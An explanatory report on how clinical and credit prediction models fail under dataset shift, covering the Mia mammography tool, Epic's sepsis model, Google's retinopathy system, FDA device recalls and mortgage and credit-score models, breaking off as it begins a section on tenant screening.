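Mia, an AI model for breast screening, scores each set of mammograms from 0 to 1 and recommends recalling the woman for further tests if the score reaches a threshold. Researchers in Scotland ran it on mammograms from 55,916 screening visits between April 2016 and March 2019. Kheiron, the company that makes Mia, had trained and tested it on images from four manufacturers' machines, including Hologic's, but had never evaluated it on the particular Hologic machine that these clinics used. At Kheiron's preset threshold, Mia would have recommended recalling 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% that the screening service actually recalled.

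Mia still ranked mammograms accurately by how suspicious they were, with an AUROC of 0.95. But its scores were too high for the threshold, so the researchers asked Kheiron to calculate a new threshold from a sample of local mammograms.

With the new threshold in place, Mia's recall rate jumped partway through the study on four of the five machines, on different dates. According to the image files, the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' own software from version 1.7 to version 1.8. Mia had not changed, but its monthly recall rate roughly tripled, from 8–13% on the old version to 24–39% on the new one. The first human reader's monthly rate was 4–7% before the upgrade and 3–8% after it, so whatever had changed in the images made little difference to people.

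There were two separate problems in this case. Using the preset threshold on an unfamiliar machine produced a recall rate of nearly 50%, and more than 80% of the screening visits took place before the upgrades. The threefold jump in recalls after the upgrades appeared only once the researchers had corrected the threshold. The Royal College of Radiologists combines the two problems, saying that the upgrade tripled the recall rate to nearly 50%. A hospital that checked the tool only after upgrades would have caught the first problem too late, and one that calibrated it only at installation would have missed the second.

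With separate thresholds for the two software versions, Mia's recall rate fell to 13.0%, and it would have caught 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found. The first human reader caught 86.1% of them and recalled 5.4% of women. So calibration made the tool usable, but it would still have recalled more than twice as many women as the human reader.

Calibration also takes data that a clinic may not have. The sample used to set the new threshold contained 16,204 screening visits, including 200 women with confirmed cancer. There were so few cancers from after the upgrade that the researchers had to supply 35 more. At this service's rate of about eight screen-detected cancers per 1,000 visits, a clinic would need more than 4,000 visits to collect 35, which it couldn't do in the week after an upgrade.

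A clinic would soon notice an error like the Scottish one, in which the AI flags a third or a half of all women for recall. If the upgrade had lowered Mia's scores instead, the tool would have recalled fewer women and missed more cancers, and the clinic might have seen the lighter workload as a benefit.

Google had a similar problem with its own mammography model. On 115,973 past mammograms from five National Health Service (NHS) screening services, the model found more cancers than the first human reader, with nearly the same specificity. Researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it influence care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that the new cases differed enough from the old ones that the model needed a new threshold, even after such a large retrospective test.

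Knowing which manufacturers' machines produced a training set isn't enough to predict these problems. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (2026) breaks down a collection of about 40,000 mammography studies by machine and software version. Hologic machines produced 71% of the studies, but the two software versions from the Scottish clinics account for only 1.8% and 2.5%. A training set could therefore be mostly Hologic and still have few images like those a particular clinic produces.

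Sometimes the AI itself changes. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a tool that counts and measures lung nodules on chest CT scans. Its results looked different after a software update, and an internal audit compared the old and new versions on the same scans. The two versions gave different nodule counts in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, their measurements of a nodule's size also differed by enough to change the follow-up.

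The college doesn't name the product or say how many scans were involved, and the audit doesn't show which version was more accurate, so the update may have been an improvement. But doctors often judge a nodule by whether it has grown since the last scan. If the old version measured the earlier scan and the new version measured the later one, some of the apparent growth or shrinkage could come from the update. The new version also needs its own validation evidence.

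### Google's eye-disease model in Thai clinics

The tests above all used existing images, but taking the image can be difficult in an ordinary clinic. Google developed a model to detect diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes its use at 11 clinics in Thailand, based on observations of the work and interviews with nurses. Before the clinics had the model, nurses, whose skill at judging the images varied, assessed each photograph and then sent it to an eye specialist for review. The model gave a result during the patient's visit.

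To guard against silent failure, the system rejected photographs below a certain quality. During the first six months, it rejected 21% of all photographs. Many of the clinics had no room that staff could darken properly, and patients' pupils stay small in a bright room, which makes a good photograph harder to take. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another site on another day. For some, this meant a long trip and time off work, even though they might have had no eye disease.

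The safeguard worked in one sense, because the system rejected images outside its validated conditions. The problem was the *fallback*, which is what a system or its operator does outside those conditions. Referring a patient to a specialist is a sensible fallback for an occasional bad photograph, but the clinics needed it for about one in five. Google could have accepted poorer images, at the risk of missing disease. Better lighting would have avoided that choice, but it was up to the clinics and didn't involve the model.

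An accuracy test on good photographs can't reveal this problem because it leaves out the images the system would reject. Emma Beede, who led the study for Google, argued in NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* that such systems should be evaluated in real clinics before they are widely deployed. The study relied mainly on observation and interviews, so it can't show how many patients skipped the second appointment or lost sight as a result.

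### How common are these failures?

Nobody publishes how often hospitals use imaging models outside their validated conditions, or how many patients this harms. The closest public figures are for recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a product. Of 903 AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA authorized between August 1995 and August 2024, manufacturers had recalled 43, or 4.8%, by the end of that period. The median time from authorization to recall was 458 days.

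The researchers who compiled these figures also estimated a recall hazard ratio of 3.33 for devices with reports of incorrect use, which means that at any given time these devices faced about 3.3 times the risk of recall that others did. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true ratio under their statistical model, runs from 0.97 to 10.71. The data suggest an association, but the interval just includes 1, which would mean no association, and also includes a tenfold difference in risk.

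Incorrect use is different from use outside validated conditions. A technician can mishandle a device while scanning the kind of patient it was tested on. Following the instructions perfectly doesn't guarantee that a hospital is within the validated conditions, and a Scottish clinic would have been outside them if it had installed Mia with its preset threshold.

The same researchers concluded that devices with no information about clinical studies were more likely to face recall. The evidence for this is weaker still, with a hazard ratio of 1.39 and an interval from 0.84 to 3.52.

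Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and co-authors found somewhat more recalled devices in a study published in August 2025. According to MedTech Dive, they examined 950 AI devices that the FDA authorized through November 2024 and linked 60 of them (6.3%) to 182 recall events. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. The two studies must cover many of the same devices and end only three months apart, so much of the difference between their counts of 43 and 60 recalled devices probably comes from how each team matched recalls to products.

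The most common causes of recall in Dai's study were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delay or loss of function. Devices that had gone through clinical validation had fewer recalls. Dai attributes many of the recalls to the FDA's 510(k) pathway, through which most AI devices reach the market. The pathway requires a maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but generally doesn't require a clinical study.

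That explanation is plausible, but recalls also depend on how widely hospitals use a product and how closely people monitor it. Publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices in the study and accounted for more than 90% of the recall events. Their recalled devices had less validation than those from private firms, which fits Dai's account. But if public companies also sell to more hospitals, their products have more chances to fail and more users to report failures.

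The 4.8% and 6.3% figures are shares of products, not rates of harm, and one product may analyze a few hundred scans while another analyzes millions. A recall may fix a fault before it hurts anyone. It may also have nothing to do with use outside validated conditions, since some recalls in the 903-device study involved temperature or labeling problems.

Recalls will also miss many of the failures described above. If a hospital uses a sound product made for adults on a baby, the manufacturer may have nothing to correct. If staff mistake the absence of an alert for a clean result, the software hasn't malfunctioned. In the Thai clinics, the system worked as designed, but patients still had to make extra trips.

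Incident reports could in principle capture such events, but only if someone notices the error and connects it to the AI. A radiologist who misses a bleed on an unflagged scan may never learn that the triage tool missed it too, and the hospital may record the event as a human mistake. A hospital that looks carefully for errors will therefore report more incidents than one that doesn't, even if its patients are safer. The reports also can't show how common these errors are, because nobody publishes how often hospitals use the tools this way. Ten reports about children would suggest a much higher error rate if hospitals had run adult tools on a hundred children than if they had run them on a million.

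Clinical trials would be a better source, but few exist. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorized through December 5, 2025. They linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and three of those trials measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Almost all of the trials excluded children. The search relied on trial registrations linked from the FDA's summaries of each device, so it could have missed trials that hospitals or universities later ran independently. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that the FDA has monitoring data it doesn't publish, so a lack of public evidence doesn't prove a lack of oversight.

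To estimate a rate of harm, researchers would need to know how many scans a tool had processed outside its validated conditions and what later happened to those patients. Hospitals already hold much of this information, since the image files that revealed the Scottish upgrade also record details such as the patient's age and the type of scanner. Most hospitals could begin an audit without collecting new data, but they would have to link those records to the tool's outputs and the eventual diagnoses.

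## What does the Epic sepsis model show about drift and local validation?

Researchers at several US hospitals have audited a sepsis prediction model this way, linking its scores to patients' diagnoses and the times of their treatment. The model's developer, Epic Systems, supplies health record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, and hundreds of hospitals have used the model.

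### From patient record to alert

Version 1 of the model is a penalized logistic regression that Epic trained on data from three health systems. It adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a risk score from 0 to 100. The inputs include demographic details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*). Many hospitals recalculate the score every 15 or 20 minutes.

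Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. The two Houston emergency departments studied in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) used a threshold of 6. When a doctor or nurse opened the chart of a patient who had reached that score, a warning interrupted them.

### The Michigan validation

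Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model in the model's information sheet. University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019 at their own hospital, which had supplied none of the training data. They found an AUROC of 0.63 when they counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis.

At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%). About 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Doctors had also spotted many of those cases themselves. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

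Epic objected that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms, Healthcare Innovation reported. But Michigan's threshold of 6 was within Epic's suggested range. A higher threshold would have missed even more cases and could not have changed the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Healthcare Innovation also mentioned a study of about 11,500 patients that linked Epic's system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The study is relevant because even a mediocre predictor could prompt better care, but an association can't establish that the alerts caused the improvement.

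Epic and Michigan defined sepsis differently, so the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures doesn't only reflect how badly the model transferred to a new hospital. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one.

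Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked at Epic, had also used billing codes when they tested the model at five Colorado hospitals. They found an AUROC of 0.73, better than the hospitals' existing warning score, which had 0.62. But the model typically reached the alert threshold seven hours after the patient's first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

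### Antibiotic orders as a predictor

The model's use of medication data helps explain why alerts came late. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the model counts the order as a sign of sepsis and raises the patient's score. This may trigger an alert for a diagnosis the doctor already suspects. A retrospective test still counts the alert as a successful prediction if the patient later meets the formal criteria for sepsis.

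Researchers call this *label leakage*, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured its possible effect in 77,582 Michigan hospital stays by changing which of the model's scores they counted. They took an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician already suspected sepsis.

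| Scores counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases caught | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. Most of the model's apparent accuracy came from scores calculated after clinicians had begun to act, and in 85% of cases clinicians acted before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

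Antibiotics can't account for the whole drop, though. Earlier in a stay, any model has fewer test results to use. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The larger fall in Epic's model fits the leakage explanation, but the researchers didn't test Epic's model with antibiotics removed.

A model can use antibiotics as a shortcut for identifying sepsis, just as it can use chest tubes to identify collapsed lungs in X-rays. This shortcut could work at any hospital, so an external test also has to compare the time of each alert with the time of treatment. In Houston, the alert appeared in 2,253 of 5,433 emergency visits with sepsis, and in half of those 2,253 it came after the sepsis had begun.

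### Alerts during the pandemic

The Michigan validation used data from before Covid-19. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, the university's hospital paused the alerts because nurses reported that there were too many.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked the nurses' impression against alert counts. They applied an alert threshold of 6 at hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, and counted at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the hospitals' first Covid-19 cases, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) triggered an alert on an average day. Three weeks after, 1,363 of 6,634 (21%) did. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%.

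Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, which removed many of the healthier patients. That would raise the share of patients with alerts, but it doesn't explain the whole rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be only 14%. The rest of the rise must come from sicker patients or some other change in the data the model received.

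Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the extra alerts spurious in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* and say that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be concept shift, since a fever that once suggested a bacterial infection might now come from a virus. Their account is well informed, because a coauthor chaired the Michigan committee that switched the model off.

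But Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy. Their data show a heavier burden of alerts but don't establish that the model made more errors. Covid-19 patients were often very ill, and more than a quarter of those in hospital during the first wave went to intensive care or died. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had Covid-19. A model can rank patients equally well and still produce many more false alarms at a fixed threshold, as the Scottish mammography study found, so it's still unclear whether the sepsis model made more errors.

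The hospital had a reason to pause the alerts even if they were accurate. Its staff were overstretched, and hospitals had mostly designed their responses to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, so an alert could have set off the wrong routine for a Covid-19 patient.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Epic also changed the definition of sepsis used in training to Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires signs of both infection and organ dysfunction.

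*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, February 2026) covers 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. All four had tuned the model locally before switching it on. To compare them, the researchers found the score threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
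|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

Version 2 clearly outperformed version 1, which ran in the background on the same patients and had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 also did much better on the timing problem. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90, and correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders.

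But the thresholds don't carry over from one hospital to another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. A hospital can't choose by AUROC alone either. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon or Emory, because sepsis was rarer there.

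The results probably differ partly because the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients arrive with than sepsis that develops during their stay. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Version 1's performance had also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

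### What local tuning fixed

None of the four health systems tested version 2 untuned, so it is hard to tell how much of its improvement came from tuning. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the untuned model at three Boston-area hospitals, with the scores hidden from clinicians. The AUROC was 0.86, well within the range of the tuned versions. This suggests that much of the gain came from Epic's redesign, although the patients and test details differed.

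The Boston study also found that the result depended heavily on what counted as a prediction. The AUROC of 0.86 used each patient's highest score, taken over the whole stay for patients without sepsis and over the last eight hours before onset for patients with it. This method leaves out false alarms earlier in the stays of patients who later develop sepsis. When Tuttle and colleagues instead tested every hour whether a recent score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the model produced about 24 false alerts for every true one.

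Tuned models did better on a similar test, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, but staff would still have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one such case. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, which reduces the workload but risks silencing useful alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert in the Boston data, the hourly AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts closer to the onset of sepsis.

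Tuning the model cannot make up for a missing blood test. Epic advises hospitals to disregard version 2's scores during a patient's first hour if the results of a complete blood count aren't available. This limits when the model can be used, and the effect depends on how fast a hospital's laboratory works. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began within that hour and without a blood count, so the validation excluded them. The model's 60% sensitivity in the remaining cases therefore amounts to detecting about 42% of all cases.

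A hospital that validates the model locally must also decide what to count as sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a locally trained model's performance on 198,494 encounters varied substantially between three common definitions and was best on Sepsis-3. In the four-system validation, Sepsis-3 required cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated would not have counted as a case. That validation therefore can't show how often the model finds patients whom doctors would otherwise have missed entirely, and it didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

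Tuning also doesn't protect against later drift. All four health systems tuned the model on past patients and tested it for 2 to 18 months, starting immediately after installation. A model tuned on patients from 2019, for example, would have had no Covid-19 cases in its tuning data.

### Who noticed the problems

Nurses noticed the surge in alerts within weeks because they had to answer them. They were much less able to notice the 67% of sepsis cases that the model missed at Michigan, since a missed case produces no alert. Finding those cases took researchers who had both the model's scores and the eventual diagnoses. The leakage problem was even harder to find because researchers also needed the times of clinicians' orders.

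Hospitals couldn't rely on a regulator to validate or monitor Epic's sepsis model. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* notes that the model didn't need FDA review before use and that no formal system monitored its performance across hospitals.

Some hospitals still used version 1 after the Michigan results came out. The Houston hospitals switched it on in December 2022, more than a year later. Michigan resumed version 1 alerts before moving to version 2 in November 2024. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organizations with a total of 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organizations were still using version 1.

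## What happened when credit models were reused or the economy changed?

A credit model is already based on old evidence when it goes into use, because a lender may wait two years to learn whether a borrower will default. A hospital, by contrast, usually learns within days whether a patient has sepsis.

### How a scorecard works

Many lenders estimate the risk of default with a *scorecard*, a table of points based on a logistic regression. Like version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, the regression adds up weighted facts, here an applicant's missed payments, existing debts and so on. It then converts the total, z, into a probability:

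P(default) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Banks choose their own definition of default, but it usually means three missed payments in 12 months, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) notes that scorecards commonly use five to fifteen facts. Developers divide each fact into bands and rescale the weights into points, so that a higher total means lower risk.

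*Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) includes an example scorecard in which every borrower starts with 385 points. Borrowers using no more than about 26% of their revolving credit, such as credit cards, gain 8 points, while those using more than about 59% lose 13. In the data behind the scorecard, 35% of the first group defaulted, compared with 78% of the second.

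In that data, 52% of the borrowers defaulted, far more than in most lending. If a lender used the same table for applicants who rarely default, the points might still rank them in the right order, but the probabilities would be much too high. The lender could check the probabilities by counting defaults. Among 100 borrowers with an average predicted risk of 5%, about five should default if the probabilities are accurate.

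It takes time to find out which borrowers fall behind. The Equifax Risk Score, for example, predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind within the next 24 months (Kowalik, Liu and Wang, 2021, *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*). A developer can train such a model only on borrowers whose 24 months are over. A *Comment* on credit scoring adds that developers also need enough applications to cover seasonal differences, and then need time to prepare the data, build the model and install it.

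Suppose a lender collects applications for a year, waits two more years to see whether the last borrowers repay, and spends six months building the model. When the model is first used, the newest loans in its training data are two and a half years old and the oldest are three and a half. Scorecards are expensive to develop, so the lender will probably want to keep this one for several more years.

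Hand argues in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that this delay hurts complicated models more than simple ones. A simple linear model captures most of the difference between good and bad borrowers. A more complicated model gets its extra accuracy from finer patterns, which become less relevant as the population drifts.

### The mortgage model that missed the defaults

The best-known study of a credit model breaking down is Rajan, Seru and Vig's *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2009), which covers US subprime mortgages, or loans to borrowers with weak credit. Lenders *securitized* many of these mortgages, meaning that they sold them to investors, who then bore the risk of default. They securitized about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006.

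Rajan and colleagues argue that lenders chose borrowers less carefully when they planned to sell the loans to investors. Suppose two applicants have the same credit score and want to borrow the same share of a home's value, but one is likely to lose their job. A loan officer might discover this in an interview. A lender who keeps the loan has good reason to spend time on that, but one who plans to sell it has little, because investors can't verify what the officer learned and so won't pay more for a carefully chosen loan. As a result, more borrowers will default, even though applicants' recorded details look the same as before.

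To test this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to about 267,500 securitized loans issued from 1997 to 2000, when securitization was less common. Its inputs included the borrower's credit score, the ratio of the loan to the home's value, the interest rate, the type of loan and whether the borrower had documented their income and assets. They kept the model fixed and used it to predict which later loans would default within two years. The predicted rates below are the actual rates minus the study's average errors.

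| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

The model missed more than three quarters of the defaults among the 2006 loans. It also predicted fewer defaults than it had for the 2001 loans, although the actual rate had doubled. Borrowers' average credit score had risen from 611 to 636 over those years, which would have lowered the model's estimates of default risk.

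Falling house prices can't account for the model's errors on loans from 2001 to 2004, because national prices didn't drop below their level of two years earlier until August 2007. But they account for much of the error on later loans. Retraining the model on all loans up to 2005 reduced the error for 2006 loans from 25.5 points to 15.1. Adding the actual change in house prices over the two years after each loan, which nobody could have known at the time, reduced it to 6.1.

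The headline error is much larger than changes in lenders' behavior alone can explain. The remaining 6.1 points don't isolate the effect of those changes either. The newer training data would already have reflected some of that effect, and other changes in the economy could explain part of the remainder.

Two other results support the explanation based on incentives. First, the errors were larger where an interview would have mattered most. The model, retrained yearly but given no information about future house prices, underpredicted defaults on 2006 loans by 20.1 points for borrowers with little documentation and by 9.8 points for those with full documentation. Second, when Rajan and colleagues trained a model on early low-documentation loans and tested it on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitization became dominant, the average error was under one point and not statistically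 significant.

This is concept shift, so lenders' routine checks for changes in their applicants' attributes can't reveal it on their own. A longer loan history would not necessarily have helped either. Rajan and colleagues warn that it could make the predictions worse by mixing loans from periods when lenders behaved differently.

### The same failure without securitization

In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) used millions of US mortgages from 2004 to 2016 to test whether securitization alone made default models unreliable. The kind of securitization that Rajan and colleagues studied had collapsed around 2008, so if it were the only cause, the models should have become reliable after that. Kiefer and Mayock trained a separate model on each year's loans, then compared predicted with actual defaults in every other year, a check that international banking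 rules also require of lenders.

The models predicted defaults poorly before and after 2008. One trained on 2006 home-purchase loans predicted that about 7.4% of the 2007 loans would default, but 11.8% did. Overestimates were proportionally even larger: a model trained on the 2007 loans predicted a default rate of about 6.6% for 2015, when the actual rate was 1.4%. The models were much more accurate when conditions were stable. One trained on 2012 loans predicted the number of defaults to within 20% of the actual number in each of the following four years.

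Kiefer and Mayock also gave the models the actual changes in unemployment, house prices and mortgage rates after each loan was made. This improved the predictions, but a model trained on 2009 loans still overpredicted defaults on 2015 purchase loans by 42%. The relationship between the inputs and default had also changed. Among 2007 borrowers, those who made no down payment were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than otherwise similar borrowers who put down more than 40%. For 2016 purchase loans, the difference was 0.9 points.

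The random forest, a more flexible machine-learning method, usually did worse than logistic regression on later or earlier loans, as Hand's argument would suggest. Training on a mixture of good and bad years generally made logistic regression more stable but had little effect on the random forest.

These results show that a default model can fail without the change in lenders' incentives that Rajan and colleagues describe, though that change could still have caused much of the damage before 2007.

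Underpredicting defaults is the better-known error because investors lose money and notice. Overpredicting them harms people who are refused loans they would have repaid. The lender may never discover this mistake, because it can't observe whether someone would have repaid a loan they never received.

### Credit scores during the pandemic

The average household credit score rose from about 712 in March 2020 to 719 in September, according to Kowalik and colleagues, even though US unemployment reached 14.8% in April. Scores near the bottom of the range rose most.

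One reason was that the CARES Act, the main US relief law, let many borrowers pause their payments without damage to their credit records, an arrangement called forbearance. *What's Next for Forborne Borrowers?* (2021), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog Liberty Street Economics, explains that credit reports treated people in forbearance as if they were still paying. By March 2021, the scores of mortgage borrowers who had used forbearance had risen by an average of 14 points in a year, compared with 7 points for other mortgage borrowers. Forbearance users who started with scores below 620 gained 57 points.

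Before the pandemic, a record without recent missed payments meant that the borrower had paid. During the pandemic, it could also mean that the lender had let the borrower skip payments. The blog warned that credit scores might become less useful to lenders for a while.

But forbearance wasn't the main cause of the overall rise, because too few households used it. Kowalik and colleagues attribute most of the rise to households using less of their credit card limits, which they link to government payments and reduced spending during lockdowns. The higher scores were correct in one sense, because a household that has paid down its cards is safer while its balances stay low. But a lender choosing borrowers in 2021 needed to know how they would behave after the government payments stopped and the lockdowns ended.

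In *The Role of Credit Scores*, Sánchez and Mori (2023) followed people whose scores had risen from below 600 to above it. These people's rate of late credit card payments had always been about the same as everyone else's, but after the pandemic it was clearly higher and stayed higher. The researchers call this suggestive evidence that people whose scores improved during the pandemic were less financially secure than earlier improvers. FOX6's *Loan delinquencies could be early sign of economic trouble* (2023) cites a rough measure of the distortion from the Wall Street Journal. Credit card and personal loan customers who borrowed in mid-2021 were falling behind at rates similar to those of earlier customers with scores 25 points lower. For car loans, the difference was 10 points.

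Relief and forced savings were pushing credit scores up in 2021 and 2022, so a lender that kept the same minimum score was taking more risk without having decided to. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, concludes in *Credit card delinquencies are higher than in 2019* that this is roughly what happened. Lenders even loosened their standards slightly in those years. The regulator attributes the later rise in missed payments above 2019 levels to this riskier mix of borrowers.

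### Upstart's account of its model

Interest rates and inflation then rose in 2022, which tested lenders that used machine learning. One was Upstart, whose platform assesses borrowers for banks and other institutions that fund the loans. In March 2022, Wedbush Securities analyst David Chiaverini downgraded Upstart's shares because loans from 2021 seemed to be deteriorating faster than those from 2018 to 2020. He warned that the model had "yet to be battle-tested" in a real recession (S&P Global, 2022).

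Upstart (2022) gave a more favorable account in its second-quarter report to investors. It said that loan buyers had a target return of about 8% a year. Of the 17 quarterly groups of loans since the start of 2018, 12 had beaten the target so far, and the company expected the other five to fall short. Someone who had invested equally in all 17 could expect 9.8%, but an institution that had bought only in the five weak quarters could expect less than the target. The 9.8% figure also depended partly on forecasts for loans that borrowers were still repaying.

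Upstart also argued that investors should separate the effect of the economy from flaws in the model, and that the essential test of a model is how well it ranks borrowers by risk. But the Scottish mammography study found that good ranking isn't enough. If a model predicts that 5% of loans will default and 10% do, a buyer who paid a price based on the prediction will lose money.

The company evidently saw that the level of defaults mattered too. In its *UPST Q3 2022 Earnings Call* (2022), it described a new monthly index intended to estimate the expected level of default in a given period. In its fourth-quarter report, Upstart told investors that it had significantly improved the model's ability to react to economic conditions. These are the company's own claims, and Kiefer and Mayock's results are a reason for some caution, since their mortgage models stayed inaccurate even with perfect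 economic forecasts. A lender that updates its model every month might do better than Kiefer and Mayock did with fixed models.

### Credit records in hiring

In the cases so far, lenders used credit models to predict repayment. Some US employers also check applicants' credit records when hiring. This is repurposing, because evidence that a record predicts missed loan payments doesn't show that it predicts job performance.

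Researchers have looked for such evidence, with mixed results. Jerry Palmer and Laura Koppes compared credit histories with performance ratings and terminations for 178 people in financial services and collections jobs at a large employer, which paid for the research. Of the 178, 108 still worked there and 70 had lost their jobs, according to Demos' *Discrediting Workers*, a brief in favor of banning employment credit checks. Palmer and Koppes's 2012 paper concluded that credit history did not help predict performance or turnover, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Credit Screenings Lead to Unfair Hiring*.

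The sample was small, so the study could have missed a weak relationship. The sample also included only people the employer had hired. If the employer had rejected the applicants with the worst records, the study couldn't show how they would have performed.

Bernerth, Taylor and colleagues (2012) found in *An Empirical Investigation of Dispositional Antecedents and Performance-Related Outcomes of Credit Scores* that employees with higher credit scores tended to perform their tasks better and be more helpful at work, as Fox Business' *Should Employers Use Credit Scores to Hire Employees?* reports. But the scores had no significant relationship with theft or other misconduct, which many companies give as their reason for checking credit. Daniel Whitman, a coauthor, didn't think the positive result justified using scores in hiring, because structured interviews and skills tests are more relevant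 to the job and less invasive.

In a third study, researchers tried to isolate the part of a person's credit status that reflects lasting character rather than circumstances. That part was not significantly related to productivity, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau. This might help explain the disagreement, because a credit record reflects both habits and bad luck, such as illness or a layoff.

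The studies give little support for using credit checks to prevent theft and conflicting evidence on whether they predict performance. The checks could also do considerable harm. The Administration for Children and Families' *Preemployment Credit Checks* reports that a quarter of US adults with a credit report have a debt in collections, and that people with low incomes are the most likely to have late payments on record. Someone who loses a job and falls behind on bills could then fail a credit check for the next job, which would make it harder to catch up.

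### Tenant scores and housing vouchers

Landlords also use scores to choose tenants. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, Mary Louis and other rental applicants in Massachusetts sued SafeRent Solutions, which screens tenants for landlords across the US. The applicants had housing vouchers, through which the government pays part of a low-income tenant's rent.

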